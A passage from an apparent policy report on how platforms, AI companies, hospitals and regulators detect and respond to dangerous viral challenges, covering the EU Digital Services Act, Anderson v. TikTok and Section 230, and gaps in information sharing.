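- The third lets him share the answer with other users. The shared answer can count as user-generated content, which the duties also cover.

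The boy is in the same danger each time. The difference matters especially for new trends, because an assistant that doesn't search is most likely to guess what an unfamiliar name means.

### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, but it does not single out stunts. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services, once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

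The Act lets the Commission order the largest platforms to examine and limit their part in a crisis, if a board of national regulators first recommends it. The law defines a crisis as a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. As in Britain, a viral dare would rarely meet that threshold.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok wave. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators have not fully enforced the old ones. She has a good case for X in the EU, because X already had a duty to assess risks and left Grok out of its assessment. Her argument is weaker in Britain, where faster enforcement would not have helped with images made in the separate Grok app because Ofcom lacked the power to investigate them.

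### Anderson v. TikTok

American law relies more on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Nylah Anderson was ten when she died after watching videos of the "blackout challenge", the newer name for the choking game, on her personalised TikTok feed. Her mother sued TikTok, which relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a provision that protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

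In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok had to face a lawsuit over the "blackout challenge". According to *Tiktok blackout challenge lawsuit appeals court*, the judges held that TikTok's recommendations to particular users were the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. TikTok's algorithm had shown videos of the challenge to a child who, by this account, had not looked for them.

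The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to go ahead. Nylah's mother would still have to prove in the trial court that the videos caused her daughter's death and that TikTok was at fault. She has a more direct link to work with than most such families, because a platform's records, unlike a national count of deaths, can show what it recommended to one account.

The court's reasoning could also matter for AI companies. The judges were not considering a chatbot, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so a dangerous answer would be even harder to describe as somebody else's speech. Other courts still give Section 230 considerable force. In July 2026 a different appeals court held that it overrides part of a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter what minors can see, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). A platform in the United States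 may therefore be sued over what it recommended to a child, even though a state may be unable to make it filter such material in advance.

### Who knows what, and whom they tell

No single organisation sees a whole trend. The table compares what each kind of body can observe with what it usually passes on.

| Body | What it can see | What it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Posts, searches, views and removed videos | Selected figures for journalists, and reports required by law |
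| AI companies | Questions, requests for images and their models' answers | Occasional research on grouped conversations, and test results |
| Hospitals and poison centres | Injuries and some patients' explanations | Public advisories, often weeks or months into a rise |
| Police | Emergency calls and the facts behind them | Public warnings, sometimes within days |
| Regulators | Whatever they can legally require companies to supply | Summaries, with most of the evidence confidential |

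Dividing the evidence this way can delay warnings. With the invented figures used earlier, a platform that saw only a rise in posts would put the chance of a real trend at 31%, and a health agency that saw only a rise in injuries would put it at 77%. If they shared their data, both would put it at 93%. If the threshold for a public warning were 50%, the platform on its own would not issue one, even though hospitals were already seeing the injuries.

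Regulators can obtain more information than anyone else, but they can't share much of it. When someone requested X's reply about Grok under Britain's freedom of information law, Ofcom refused under an exemption that applies regardless of the public interest. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since companies answer more fully when they know their replies will stay private, and an investigation has to be fair to them. But it meant that another AI company with a similar image tool could not learn from X's account of what had gone wrong.

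OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025), an entry in a public incident database, lists 18 press articles from 3 to 5 October, so anyone watching the page could have known of the prank within days. Most of the articles appear to rest on the same police appeal, though, so they add little independent evidence. The OECD's monitor has a separate entry, *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025), for the same prank in Britain and the United States. The prank would therefore count as two incidents by entry and many more by article.

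A burn unit that treated three children for the marigold challenge could tell its poison centre or issue a warning. The news would then reach an AI assistant only if the assistant happened to find a page reporting it, or if someone at the company who could edit the assistant's rules noticed it. A named contact at each AI company would let hospitals and poison centres report such cases directly. The burn unit could report that it had treated three children who had heated gel toys, without claiming to know how many others were doing it.
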